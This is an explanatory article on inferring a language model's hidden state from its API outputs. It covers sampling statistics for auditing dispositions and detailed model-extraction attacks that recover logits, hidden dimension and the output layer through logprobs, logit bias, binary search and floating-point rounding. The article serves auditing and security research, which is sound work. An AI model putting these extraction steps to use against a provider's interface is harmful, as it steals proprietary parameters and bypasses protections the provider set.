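# What large samples of model outputs reveal about a model's hidden state

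## What a model hides and what its outputs show

A large language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other providers run their largest models on their own machines and give outsiders access through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with a few numbers. The provider hides the model's internal numbers, any instructions it adds to the customer's text, and the details of training. But all of these help shape the probability distribution from which each answer is randomly drawn. Someone who collects enough answers can estimate that distribution and infer some of what produced it.

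How much a model's outputs reveal about its hidden state matters to an auditor, who may have only outputs to work with, and to the provider, who decides what the interface returns.

### How a model produces a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The customer's text goes in as a sequence of tokens. A stack of layers turns the sequence into lists of numbers, each layer reworking what the layer below passed up. At the top sits one list, usually a few thousand numbers long: the final hidden state, written $h$. The output layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies $h$ and gives every token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

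$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh.$$

The program draws one token at random from $p$, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token. An answer of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the model in this form and stress that the hidden state is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had final hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 logits therefore lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the hidden state, and the attacks in the next section exploit this.

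Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Now add 5 to every logit. Nothing happens, because the same factor turns up above and below the line:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

Outputs can therefore determine the differences between logits but not their common level, no matter how many samples are taken. This loss is harmless because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change what the model writes. Logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, also reveal only the differences. Each one equals the token's logit minus a quantity that all tokens share, so subtracting one logprob from another gives exactly the difference between the two logits.

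Many interfaces also let the user set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the draws follow the model's own probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the toy probabilities sharpen to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and as $T$ approaches zero the top token's probability approaches 100%. An auditor who does not know the temperature can recover the logits only up to an unknown scale and additive constant. Another common setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, so all other tokens never appear.

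### Four kinds of hidden information

"What the provider hides" covers things of quite different types, and a method that recovers one may be useless for the next.

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets: the matrix $W$ and everything in the layers beneath it. They stay the same for every customer and every prompt until the provider changes the model. Activations, including the final hidden state, are the numbers that the layers compute for one particular input. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three models that handle both images and text, asked whether a certain object was there, and then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers recovered information about the picture rather than the weights: the kind of blur or noise in it, the object's size and material, and some information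 about the other objects in the scene.

Hidden text is text that the model processes but the customer does not see. The usual example is the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions. Another is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the API does not show these reasoning tokens, although they take up space in the model's context and the customer pays for them. Hidden text can change overnight without any change to the model's parameters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

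The last kind of hidden state is a disposition, which is something the model tends to do across many situations. The model may favour one supplier, avoid a topic, or have a concealed goal, which is an aim that affects its behaviour but that it does not disclose when asked. A disposition is a pattern in how inputs lead to outputs and is not stored in any one place in the model. It can come from training or from a single line in the system prompt.

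An exact copy of a model's output layer would not reveal the model's disposition, because the earlier layers determine the final hidden state. Carlini and colleagues extracted the output layer from two OpenAI models (up to an unknown linear transformation) but saw no obvious way to extract the next one. A leaked system prompt shows what the provider asked the model to do, which may differ from what it does. Even the complete weights don't include a description of what the model was trained to do. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method for finding out what a model was fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) to do. In its simplest form, the method compares the next-token distributions of the original and fine-tuned models without examining the internals of either.

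An auditor can establish that a model favours one supplier without recovering any of the model's parameters.

### Levels of access

What anyone can infer depends on what the interface returns. Five levels, from weakest to strongest, cover most cases.

| Access | What the user gets at each position | What the user still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | One drawn token | The probabilities, except by drawing again and again |
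| Token rankings | The order of the likeliest tokens | The distances between them |
| Top-k logprobs | The logprobs of the k likeliest tokens | Everything below rank k |
| Logprobs with logit bias | The same, after adding chosen numbers to chosen logits | The common constant; a full set of logits takes many queries |
| Full logits | A logit for every token | The layers beneath the output layer |

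A ranking of tokens by probability doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. A model split 51 to 49 between two tokens produces the same ranking as a model split 99 to 1. Sampling at temperature zero shows only the top-ranked token.

Logit bias lets a user add a chosen number to the logits of selected tokens before sampling. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes token probabilities as read access to the logits and logit bias as write access. With both, a user can raise an obscure token into the top k, compare its logprob with a familiar token's, and subtract the added bias to recover the original difference between their logits.

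Writers on auditing use a coarser scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as sampling probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. On that scale, text-only access is black-box and the stronger levels are grey-box. Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely, for commercial models whose interfaces offered both logprobs and logit bias, so readers can't tell from the label alone what an experimenter could see. The order of the access levels is clearer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to weights above access to logprobs, and logprobs above plain querying, because anyone who holds the weights can compute the logprobs.

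Commercial interfaces differ in what they expose, and the strongest models are not the most open. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* allows up to 20 logprobs per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, does not support that setting, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol, so outsiders can study these two models only through their text and cannot choose the temperature.

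In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned logprobs, between 5 and 20 at a time. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also gives 20 as the maximum for DeepSeek and for Moonshot's Kimi as Cloudflare hosts it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get as many logprobs as they like.

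The picture experiment gives a rough sense of how much more each level reveals. The models answered in a single word, yes or no, and Fedzechkina and colleagues tried to read the object's colour, one of eight, from progressively larger sets of logits. Guessing gets 12%. For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, the two largest logits gave 14% accuracy, a set of roughly 30 to 40 gave 84%, and the activations themselves gave 85%. When the classifier could see only the 20 largest logits for each answer, as on a typical commercial interface, accuracy was between 37% and 48%, depending on how many tokens it tracked. That is well below the 85% from the activations but well above guessing. The question sometimes named the colour, but the researchers found that unnamed attributes leaked too.

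Text-only access can reveal more than the table suggests. A user can send the same context many times and count how often each token comes next. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that, with enough draws per context, tests built on these counts match the error guarantees of tests that use the probabilities directly, up to some slack in the thresholds. The number of draws needed can be large.

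### Why quantity matters

Suppose a model recommends product A over an equally good product B in 51% of its answers, where a fair model would do so in 50%. No single answer reveals this bias. A recommendation of A is 1.02 times as likely from the biased model as from the fair one, so an auditor who initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing one, put the probability that the model is biased at 50.5%.

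A count does better. If the true share is $p$, the share observed in $n$ independent answers scatters around $p$ with a typical error, the standard error, of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model gives a particular answer about half the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and half a point with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

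To say how many are enough, the auditor has to settle two risks. A false positive is an alarm about a fair model. Power is the chance of raising the alarm when the tilt is real. By convention many researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive, counting errors in both directions, and ask for 80% power. The first choice puts the alarm threshold 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. The second requires the tilted model's true share to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so that four results in five clear it. The one-point gap must therefore span 2.80 standard errors:

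$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.01^2} \approx 19{,}600.$$

This is a simple case of the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models. It assumes the auditor knows that the fair rate is exactly 50%. If the benchmark is another model whose rate must also be estimated, each model needs to give about 39,200 answers. Larger tilts take far fewer answers to detect. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 200, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

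Logprobs can replace much of this sampling. If the model names the product in its first token, one reply with logprobs shows the 51% directly, and Miller recommends using next-token probabilities wherever the task allows it. Often it doesn't. When the model reasons for a page before choosing, the probability at the final token reflects only that particular reasoning. Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and got slightly different logprobs for the same tokens each time, because the machine handling a request and the other customers' requests in the same batch affect the computation. Logprobs therefore still need to be averaged, but over far fewer replies.

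Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the choice depends on one token, a model that picks an answer 51% of the time will pick it 100% of the time at temperature zero, and the auditor can no longer estimate the original tendency from its answers.

### Comparing two distributions

A share of recommendations is one number, but an auditor often wants to know whether two sources of text differ in any way. The sources might be this month's API and last month's, or an API and a reference model, a known model that serves as the standard. A two-sample test checks for such differences, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops this approach for language models. The hypothesis tested is $P = Q$, where $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ is the API's distribution.

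The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and computes a distance between the two samples. Because the samples are random, this distance will usually be above zero even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. To measure how much distance chance alone produces, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two samples of the original sizes, recompute the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. If $P = Q$, the source labels are interchangeable, so the original distance should look like the reshuffled ones. The p-value is the share of reshuffles with a distance at least as large as the original. The auditor rejects $P = Q$ when the p-value is below a limit set beforehand, which caps the rate of false positives.

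The cap applies to each test separately, so an auditor who tested an unchanged API every hour for a year at the 5% level would get about 440 false alarms.

Power is harder to guarantee, because it depends on how the two sources differ and on which distance the auditor picked. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{1277}$ possible answers of 250 tokens. Two small samples may therefore have no answer in common, in which case counting exact matches can't tell the sources apart. Gao and colleagues did better by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, this test reached a median power of 77.4% across a set of altered models, some with watermarks in their text and some with their weights stored at lower precision. Its power was much lower for the mildest loss of precision.

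That choice of distance misses some differences between models, however much data is collected. For example, if one model writes "red car" or "blue boat", half the time each, and another writes "red boat" or "blue car", also half the time each, both use the same tokens equally often at every position. A test that compares each position separately will never tell them apart. Gao and colleagues mention other distances that would detect the difference with enough data, but those have little power in small samples. So when a test fails to reject $P = Q$, the sources may be the same, they may differ by too little to detect at this sample size, or they may differ in a way this distance cannot detect.

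### One prompt or many

A sample of 20,000 replies can come from one prompt, from 20,000 prompts with one reply each, or from anything in between, and these samples support different conclusions. With 20,000 replies to a single prompt, we can closely estimate the distribution of replies to that prompt, but we learn nothing about how the model's behaviour varies across prompts.

Miller separates the two sources of error. Let $x$ be the model's true rate on a randomly chosen prompt, $\sigma^2$ the variance of single answers around that rate, $n$ the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers to each. The variance of the overall estimate is

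$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers per prompt can cut it by more than two thirds.

Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as if they came from independent prompts can make the standard error much too small. In the same example, with 100 prompts and 200 answers to each, pooling the 20,000 answers and applying the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.35 points. For a claim about prompts in general, the correct figure is 2.9 points, about eight times as large and too large to detect a one-point tilt. The 0.35 figure would be correct if each of the 20,000 answers came from a different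 prompt.

Repeated sampling is still useful for comparing similar models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of pairs of models, giving both models in each pair the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and what remains is mostly the randomness of individual answers. Averaging over repeated answers reduces that randomness and makes the comparison much more precise. An auditor comparing an API's current answers with its earlier ones is in much the same position.

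Outputs also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits measurement error into parts due to the item asked about, the phrasing of the prompt and plain repetition. Each part shrinks as the auditor averages over more items, phrasings or repetitions, respectively. The effects of temperature, choice of model and scoring method do not shrink that way. If an auditor uses one temperature throughout, the results describe the model only at that temperature, even if the sample is large.

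These results also apply only to the prompts used to obtain them. In Gao and colleagues' definition, the auditor first fixes a distribution of prompts, and the test compares the two sources only on that distribution. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a certain company, and none of the auditor's prompts mention it, collecting more answers to those prompts will not reveal the misbehaviour. Auditors need a separate calculation to determine what they can conclude about behaviour that never appeared in the sample, and that calculation depends on how they chose the prompts.

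## Recovering logits and the output layer from an interface

Some hidden information affects the answer to every prompt, so an outsider can look for it without guessing what to ask. The clearest case is the output layer $W$, which the model uses to score every token it writes. To recover it, the outsider first turns the interface's restricted answers into full logit vectors, one per prompt. Linear algebra on a few thousand of these vectors then gives the dimension of the final hidden state. It also gives $W$, up to a transformation that the outputs do not determine. In early 2024, two groups used this approach on OpenAI's commercial models, spending less than 1,000 dollars on each model.

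### From a few logprobs to a full logit vector

Suppose an interface returns the logprobs of the five likeliest tokens and accepts a logit bias. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, and almost none of them reach the top five unaided. Let $R$, the reference token, be the likeliest one after some prompt. To study another token $i$, the user adds a large bias $B$ to its logit, which lifts it into the top five beside $R$. The interface then returns

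$$y_i = z_i + B - \log N, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log N,$$

where $N$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, including the raised one. The user doesn't know $N$, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Adding 5 to the third logit of the earlier toy model, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, gives logprobs of −3.066, −4.066 and −0.066. With the first token as reference, the formula gives −0.066 + 3.066 − 5 = −2, which is the true difference between the third and first logits. The paper by Carlini and colleagues prints this identity with the sign of $B$ reversed, which would put the third token 8 above the first instead of 2 below it. The equivalent formula in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) has the correct sign.

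The reference token takes up one of the five places, so each query gives four new logit differences, and a full vector for 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. The logits that Carlini and colleagues recovered this way agreed with the true ones to 23 bits on average, compared with the 24 bits of precision in a single-precision number.

Solving for all five places at once, without the reference token, would in theory take a fifth fewer queries. But the equations magnify small errors, and Carlini and colleagues ended up with more queries and half the precision. Finlayson and colleagues had the same problem with their own five-token formula. A large bias gives the raised tokens nearly all the probability, and the formula depends on the tiny remainder.

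Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's replies to identical requests came from a few slightly different sets of probabilities. Mixing entries from different sets would corrupt the vector, so they left two of the five places to tokens without a bias. The gap between those two tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the bias, and it identifies which set a reply came from. With four sets, this raises the estimated number of queries per vector from 25,000 to about 133,000.

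### Why comparisons are enough

The attack still works on an interface that returns only the top token's logprob and only lets the user lower a token's logit by exactly 1. Lowering token $t$ frees a little probability, and the top token gets some of it. If the top token's logprob moves from $y$ to $y'$, the probability of $t$ was

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y-y'}-1}{e^{-1}-1}.$$

In the toy model, lowering the third token's logit by 1 raises the first token's probability from 66.5% to 70.5%, and the formula gives the third token's original probability, 9.0%. The change is tiny for a very rare token, so this method is less precise than the others.

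The user can also recover logit gaps without logprobs. At temperature zero, the interface returns the token with the highest biased logit. If the user adds $\beta$ to the logit of token $i$, the interface returns that token exactly when $z_i + \beta > z_R$. Each query therefore shows whether the gap $z_R - z_i$ is smaller than $\beta$, and the user can find the gap by binary search. If the possible range is 100 wide, 17 queries are enough to locate the gap to within 0.001.

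Searching for one token at a time is slow. A quicker way is to bias many tokens at once, so that each reply names the winner among many candidates and carries more than one bit of information. Carlini and colleagues tried two versions of this and measured all six of their methods, each of which needs some form of logit bias:

| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
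|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top 5 logprobs | Solve for five tokens together | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Top token only | Search one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Top token only | Search many at once ("hyperrectangle") | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Top token only | Search many at once ("one-of-n") | 18.0 | 3.7 |

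Hiding the logprobs made the best attack use about fifteen times as many queries and reduced its precision by five bits. According to the paper's analysis, the last method in the table uses at most twice the minimum possible number of queries.

Logit bias matters more than logprobs here. Without it, a single reply with the top $k$ logprobs reveals the total probability of the unlisted tokens but not how that total is divided among them. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two distributions that fit the same reply can therefore differ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, by as much as that total. For a small mathematics model with $k = 20$, the unlisted tokens had an average total probability of 17.6%.

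A user can roughly estimate how large the logits missing from an interface's output are. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that, across several families of open models, sorted logits fall in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of their rank. Extending the line gives a fair estimate of the 5,000th largest logit, but not of which token has it.

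### The softmax bottleneck

A model's logit vectors may have 100,000 entries, but they vary in far fewer dimensions. Let $d$ be the number of entries in the final hidden state $h$. Every logit vector is $Wh$, a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of the output matrix $W$ with the entries of $h$ as weights. All the logit vectors the model can produce therefore lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

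An example with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows what follows. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose three prompts lead to the hidden states (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Their logit vectors are

$$(2, 1, 3, 1), \qquad (0, 3, 3, -3), \qquad (1, 1, 2, 0).$$

The third vector is half the first plus a sixth of the second, because the same is true of the hidden states. The vector from any fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two. If three vectors were picked at random from four-dimensional space, one would almost never be a combination of the other two, so an outsider who saw only the logits could infer that the hidden state has two entries.

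The unknown constant in each logit vector doesn't matter if the user removes it the same way every time, for instance by subtracting the reference token's logit from every logit, because the relation above still holds after the subtraction. Raw logprobs are slightly worse because each vector has its own constant, which can raise the dimension count by one.

The bottleneck also reduces the number of queries needed later. Someone who has the first two vectors in the example needs only two logit differences from a new prompt to work out the weights, and with them every other difference. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new vector takes 800 queries instead of 20,000 once someone has collected the first 4,096. Those collected vectors also differ enough between models to help identify which model produced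 an answer.

### Counting dimensions in rounded numbers

To find $d$, the outsider places the logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$ and computes its rank, the largest number of linearly independent columns. The rank can't exceed $d$, and it equals $d$ if $W$ and the collected hidden states each span all $d$ dimensions. In exact arithmetic, the outsider would add prompts until the rank stopped rising.

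Computers round, however, and a logit that is off in its last digit makes its vector stick slightly out of the space where it belongs. Strictly speaking, every new vector then raises the rank. The remedy is the singular value decomposition, which writes

$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in logit space. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, are listed in decreasing order and measure how far the collected vectors spread along each direction. The three vectors in the example have singular values of 6.06, 3.36 and 0. If one entry of these vectors is wrong by 0.01, the third singular value is no longer exactly zero, but it is at most 0.01, more than 300 times smaller than the second. The numerical rank is the number of singular values before the largest drop, measured as the ratio between neighbouring values.

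Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose dimensions are public. For Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden state has 2,048 entries, the number of large singular values grew until they had collected about 2,048 vectors and then stopped. Five of the six estimated dimensions were exact or off by one.

The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the method returned 757 dimensions instead of 768. The researchers examined the model's hidden states directly and found that, at the usual low precision, they varied in only 757 directions. At much higher precision they varied in all 768, though only very slightly in the last dozen or so. The method had therefore correctly measured how many dimensions the model uses in practice, which is not always the number in its specification. Errors in collecting the data raise the count instead, because a corrupted vector looks like a new dimension.

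Finding $d$ takes far fewer queries than finding all of $W$, because it requires logits for only slightly more than $d$ tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means about 17 million logits instead of 410 million.

### Why the matrix comes back transformed

The same decomposition gives the output layer. If $H$ is the matrix of hidden states, then $Q = WH$, and Carlini and colleagues show that

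$$U\Sigma = WG$$

for some $d \times d$ matrix $G$ that the outsider does not know. (Here the outsider keeps only the $d$ significant singular values.) More data will not reveal $G$. Double the first column of $W$ in the example and halve the first entry of every hidden state, and all the logits stay the same. Any invertible matrix $S$ allows a trade of this kind, because $(WS)(S^{-1}H) = WH$.

Carlini and colleagues prove that the rest of the network doesn't rule out such trades. For the common transformer designs, they construct a second set of weights that has a different output layer and gives identical logits on every prompt. The normalization steps inside a transformer, which rescale the hidden state, narrow the choice of $S$ to rotations and reflections, leaving about $d^2/2$ numbers undetermined instead of $d^2$. But the researchers have an efficient algorithm only for the looser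 recovery that leaves $d^2$ numbers undetermined.

The storage format might, in principle, identify which of the candidates $WG$ is the model's actual weight matrix. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only certain values, and only one candidate should consist entirely of those values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case, though particular cases might be easier.

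A transformed copy of $W$ is still informative, because some facts hold under every choice of $G$. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of tokens that a model can never rank first. In the toy matrix, the first row is the average of the third and fourth, so token 1's logit is always midway between those of tokens 3 and 4 and can never exceed both. An outsider with only $WG$ could discover that token 1 can never rank first.

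### The results of 2024

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before attacking five of its models, all available on 1 January 2024. They used the method that compares four tokens with a reference, and OpenAI confirmed every dimension they found.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it (US dollars) | Cost of the full matrix (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
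| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the output projection matrix only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other models. To check the result, it found the linear transformation $G$ that best aligned the extracted matrix with the real one and measured the remaining error. The typical entry was off by 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the paper's tests on open models, a randomly initialized matrix was off by about 0.02.

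They also inferred that OpenAI's ada and babbage models use LayerNorm, without OpenAI having to reveal it. Most language models normalize the hidden state just before the output layer, and LayerNorm is one of the two usual procedures. It first subtracts the mean of the entries, which confines the states to one fewer dimension, but then adds a constant that hides the loss. When they removed the constant by subtracting the average logit vector, the dimension count fell by one for both models, as it does when a model uses LayerNorm.

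At OpenAI's request, the paper leaves out the hidden dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 logit vectors in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit and proposed 4,096, arguing that hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two and that about 500 corrupted vectors would account for the excess.

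That estimate is much less secure than the others. Several models mentioned above, including OpenAI's babbage-002, have dimensions that are not powers of two, and 4,608, which is nine times 512, lies inside the measured range. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because known models with 4,096 dimensions tend to be that size. This second guess depends on the first, and they note that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

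OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. These changes did not block every method of recovering logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that offered a logit bias, greedy decoding and the logprob of the top token. A user could find another token's logprob by searching for the smallest bias that made greedy decoding select that token, then combining that bias with the top token's logprob.

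### Estimating the dimension without logit bias

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 most commercial providers returned a logprob only for the token actually drawn and no longer accepted a logit bias. However, OpenAI's documentation still lists logprobs for other tokens and logit bias as features of some models. The 2024 attacks fail on an interface with both restrictions.

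Ellis and colleagues showed that the hidden dimension can still be recovered. Their method, NightVision, samples from the same prompt up to a million times and records each token with its logprob. It uses prompts made of odd mixtures of characters (emoji, Braille, mathematical symbols) and a temperature of 2 to spread the probability over more tokens, so that more of them appear in the samples. After repeating this for thousands of prompts, it keeps some of the prompts and a set of tokens that appeared under every one of them. This gives a table of logprobs with no missing entries, and the table's singular values show roughly how large the hidden dimension is.

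NightVision's estimates for 32 open models were wrong by 23% on average. Twelve were within 10%, including four that were exact. Where NightVision could reach an error of 30% or less, doing so took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack would have used. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, too few tokens appeared often enough in even the largest sample, and the estimate fell well below the true hidden size of 4,096.

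The restrictions turned an exact measurement that cost a few dollars into an expensive estimate. NightVision's method for estimating the hidden dimension needs logprobs, so it doesn't work on an interface that returns none.

### Rounding errors and the missing constant

In exact arithmetic, outputs cannot reveal the common level of the logits, even to someone who can add biases. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes a way around this limit that depends on how computers round.

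The gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers doubles at every power of two. For example, it is $2^{-19}$ just below 32 and $2^{-18}$ just above. Adding a bias can carry a logit over that boundary, and whether it does depends on the logit's actual value.

Chen and Gong give an example with two possible pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The second pair is the first with 0.125 taken off both, so the two give identical probabilities. Now add 2 to the first token and $4 + 3\cdot2^{-21}$ to the second:

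- If the logits are (30, 28), the first token reaches exactly 32. The second should reach $32 + 3\cdot2^{-21}$, but the numbers available there are too far apart, and the sum rounds down to 32. The tokens tie, and the first wins if the program breaks ties in its favour.
- If the logits are (29.875, 27.875), both sums stay below 32, where the spacing is finer. The second token's sum rounds up, and it wins.

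The returned token therefore distinguishes two cases that no unbiased query could separate. By choosing further biases in the same way, the user can narrow down the first token's logit. Under the paper's assumptions, this search finds the exact stored value in at most 52 queries, without logprobs. That logit fixes the common level for the prompt, so combining it with the logit differences gives every original logit.

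The method assumes that the program adds the biases in single precision with a single rounding, picks the highest score, breaks ties in a fixed order and computes the same logits each time. It also assumes that the user knows a range containing the logit. With one preset range per model, the method recovered the logit in 504 of 704 cases across 11 open models. It was correct whenever the logit was inside the range, but it returned 103 wrong answers when the logit was outside. An adaptive version that tries two ranges and cross-checks them succeeded on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs, with about 118 queries per prompt.

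All of these tests ran on the researchers' own machines. Recovery from a commercial service would be harder because its logits are not perfectly stable. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from one to four, the recovered numbers changed for 15 of 16 prompts, though each was correct for its own run. A provider can remove the leak by subtracting the largest logit from the others before adding any bias.

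The common level matters for weight recovery because logit differences leave a second ambiguity in $W$, besides the unknown $G$. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes no probability, so the differences cannot reveal that vector. Chen and Gong resolved this ambiguity for a tiny story-writing model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and 64 hidden dimensions. From returned tokens alone, they recovered its whole output layer, up to $G$, with a relative error of a few parts per million. They used about 14,300 token choices for each of 96 or more prompts, nearly all of them to estimate the ordinary logit differences.

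### Learning the whole distribution

The attacks so far recover one matrix. Researchers have also studied in theory whether an outsider could learn to reproduce all of a model's behavior, without recovering any particular weight, using a number of queries that doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) treats a model as a probability distribution over sequences of $T$ tokens. Splitting the sequences after a given position produces a table with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every possible ending, and in each cell the probability of that ending given that beginning. The model has rank at most $S$ if this table has rank at most $S$ for every split position. Then $S$ numbers about the beginning are enough to calculate the probability of every ending. A hidden Markov model with $S$ states is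 one example. It moves at random among its states and emits a token at each step, so the past affects the future only through the current state.

Liu and Moitra prove that a learner can learn a distribution close to the model's in total variation, using a number of queries polynomial in $S$, $T$, the vocabulary size and the desired accuracy. In each query, the learner chooses any beginning and receives one random ending, so it has text-only access. Their algorithm finds a few beginnings whose rows can be combined to give all the other rows, then tracks the weights of the combination as the text grows. Small errors in the weights would normally compound with every token, so after each token the algorithm corrects the weights to describe the nearest valid distribution.

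The learner needs to choose how the texts begin. With only random samples of whole texts, it would face problems such as noisy parity, in which a bit depends on whether a secret subset of earlier bits contains an odd number of ones, but is sometimes flipped at random. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples. More samples would not help, because the obstacle is computing time.

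No one has shown that real language models have low rank in this sense, but their logits seem to have approximately low rank. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built similar tables for a range of open models. Each row is a beginning, each column is a continuation followed by one more token, and each cell holds that last token's logit. Low-rank matrices approximated these tables well, even as the tables grew. The softmax bottleneck doesn't explain this, because it applies only to the very next token, whereas here the beginning and the continuation pass through the whole network together. The pattern was absent at the start of training but emerged early.

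In one experiment, researchers wrote the row for a target prompt as a combination of the rows for nonsense prompts, then generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on the nonsense prompts. The text was coherent, and its token probabilities were closer to the model's own than were those of an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

Building on this observation, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves that if a model's logit tables are close enough to rank $d$, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a distribution close to the model's. For any prefix, the algorithm must receive the logprob of every token in the vocabulary, not just text.

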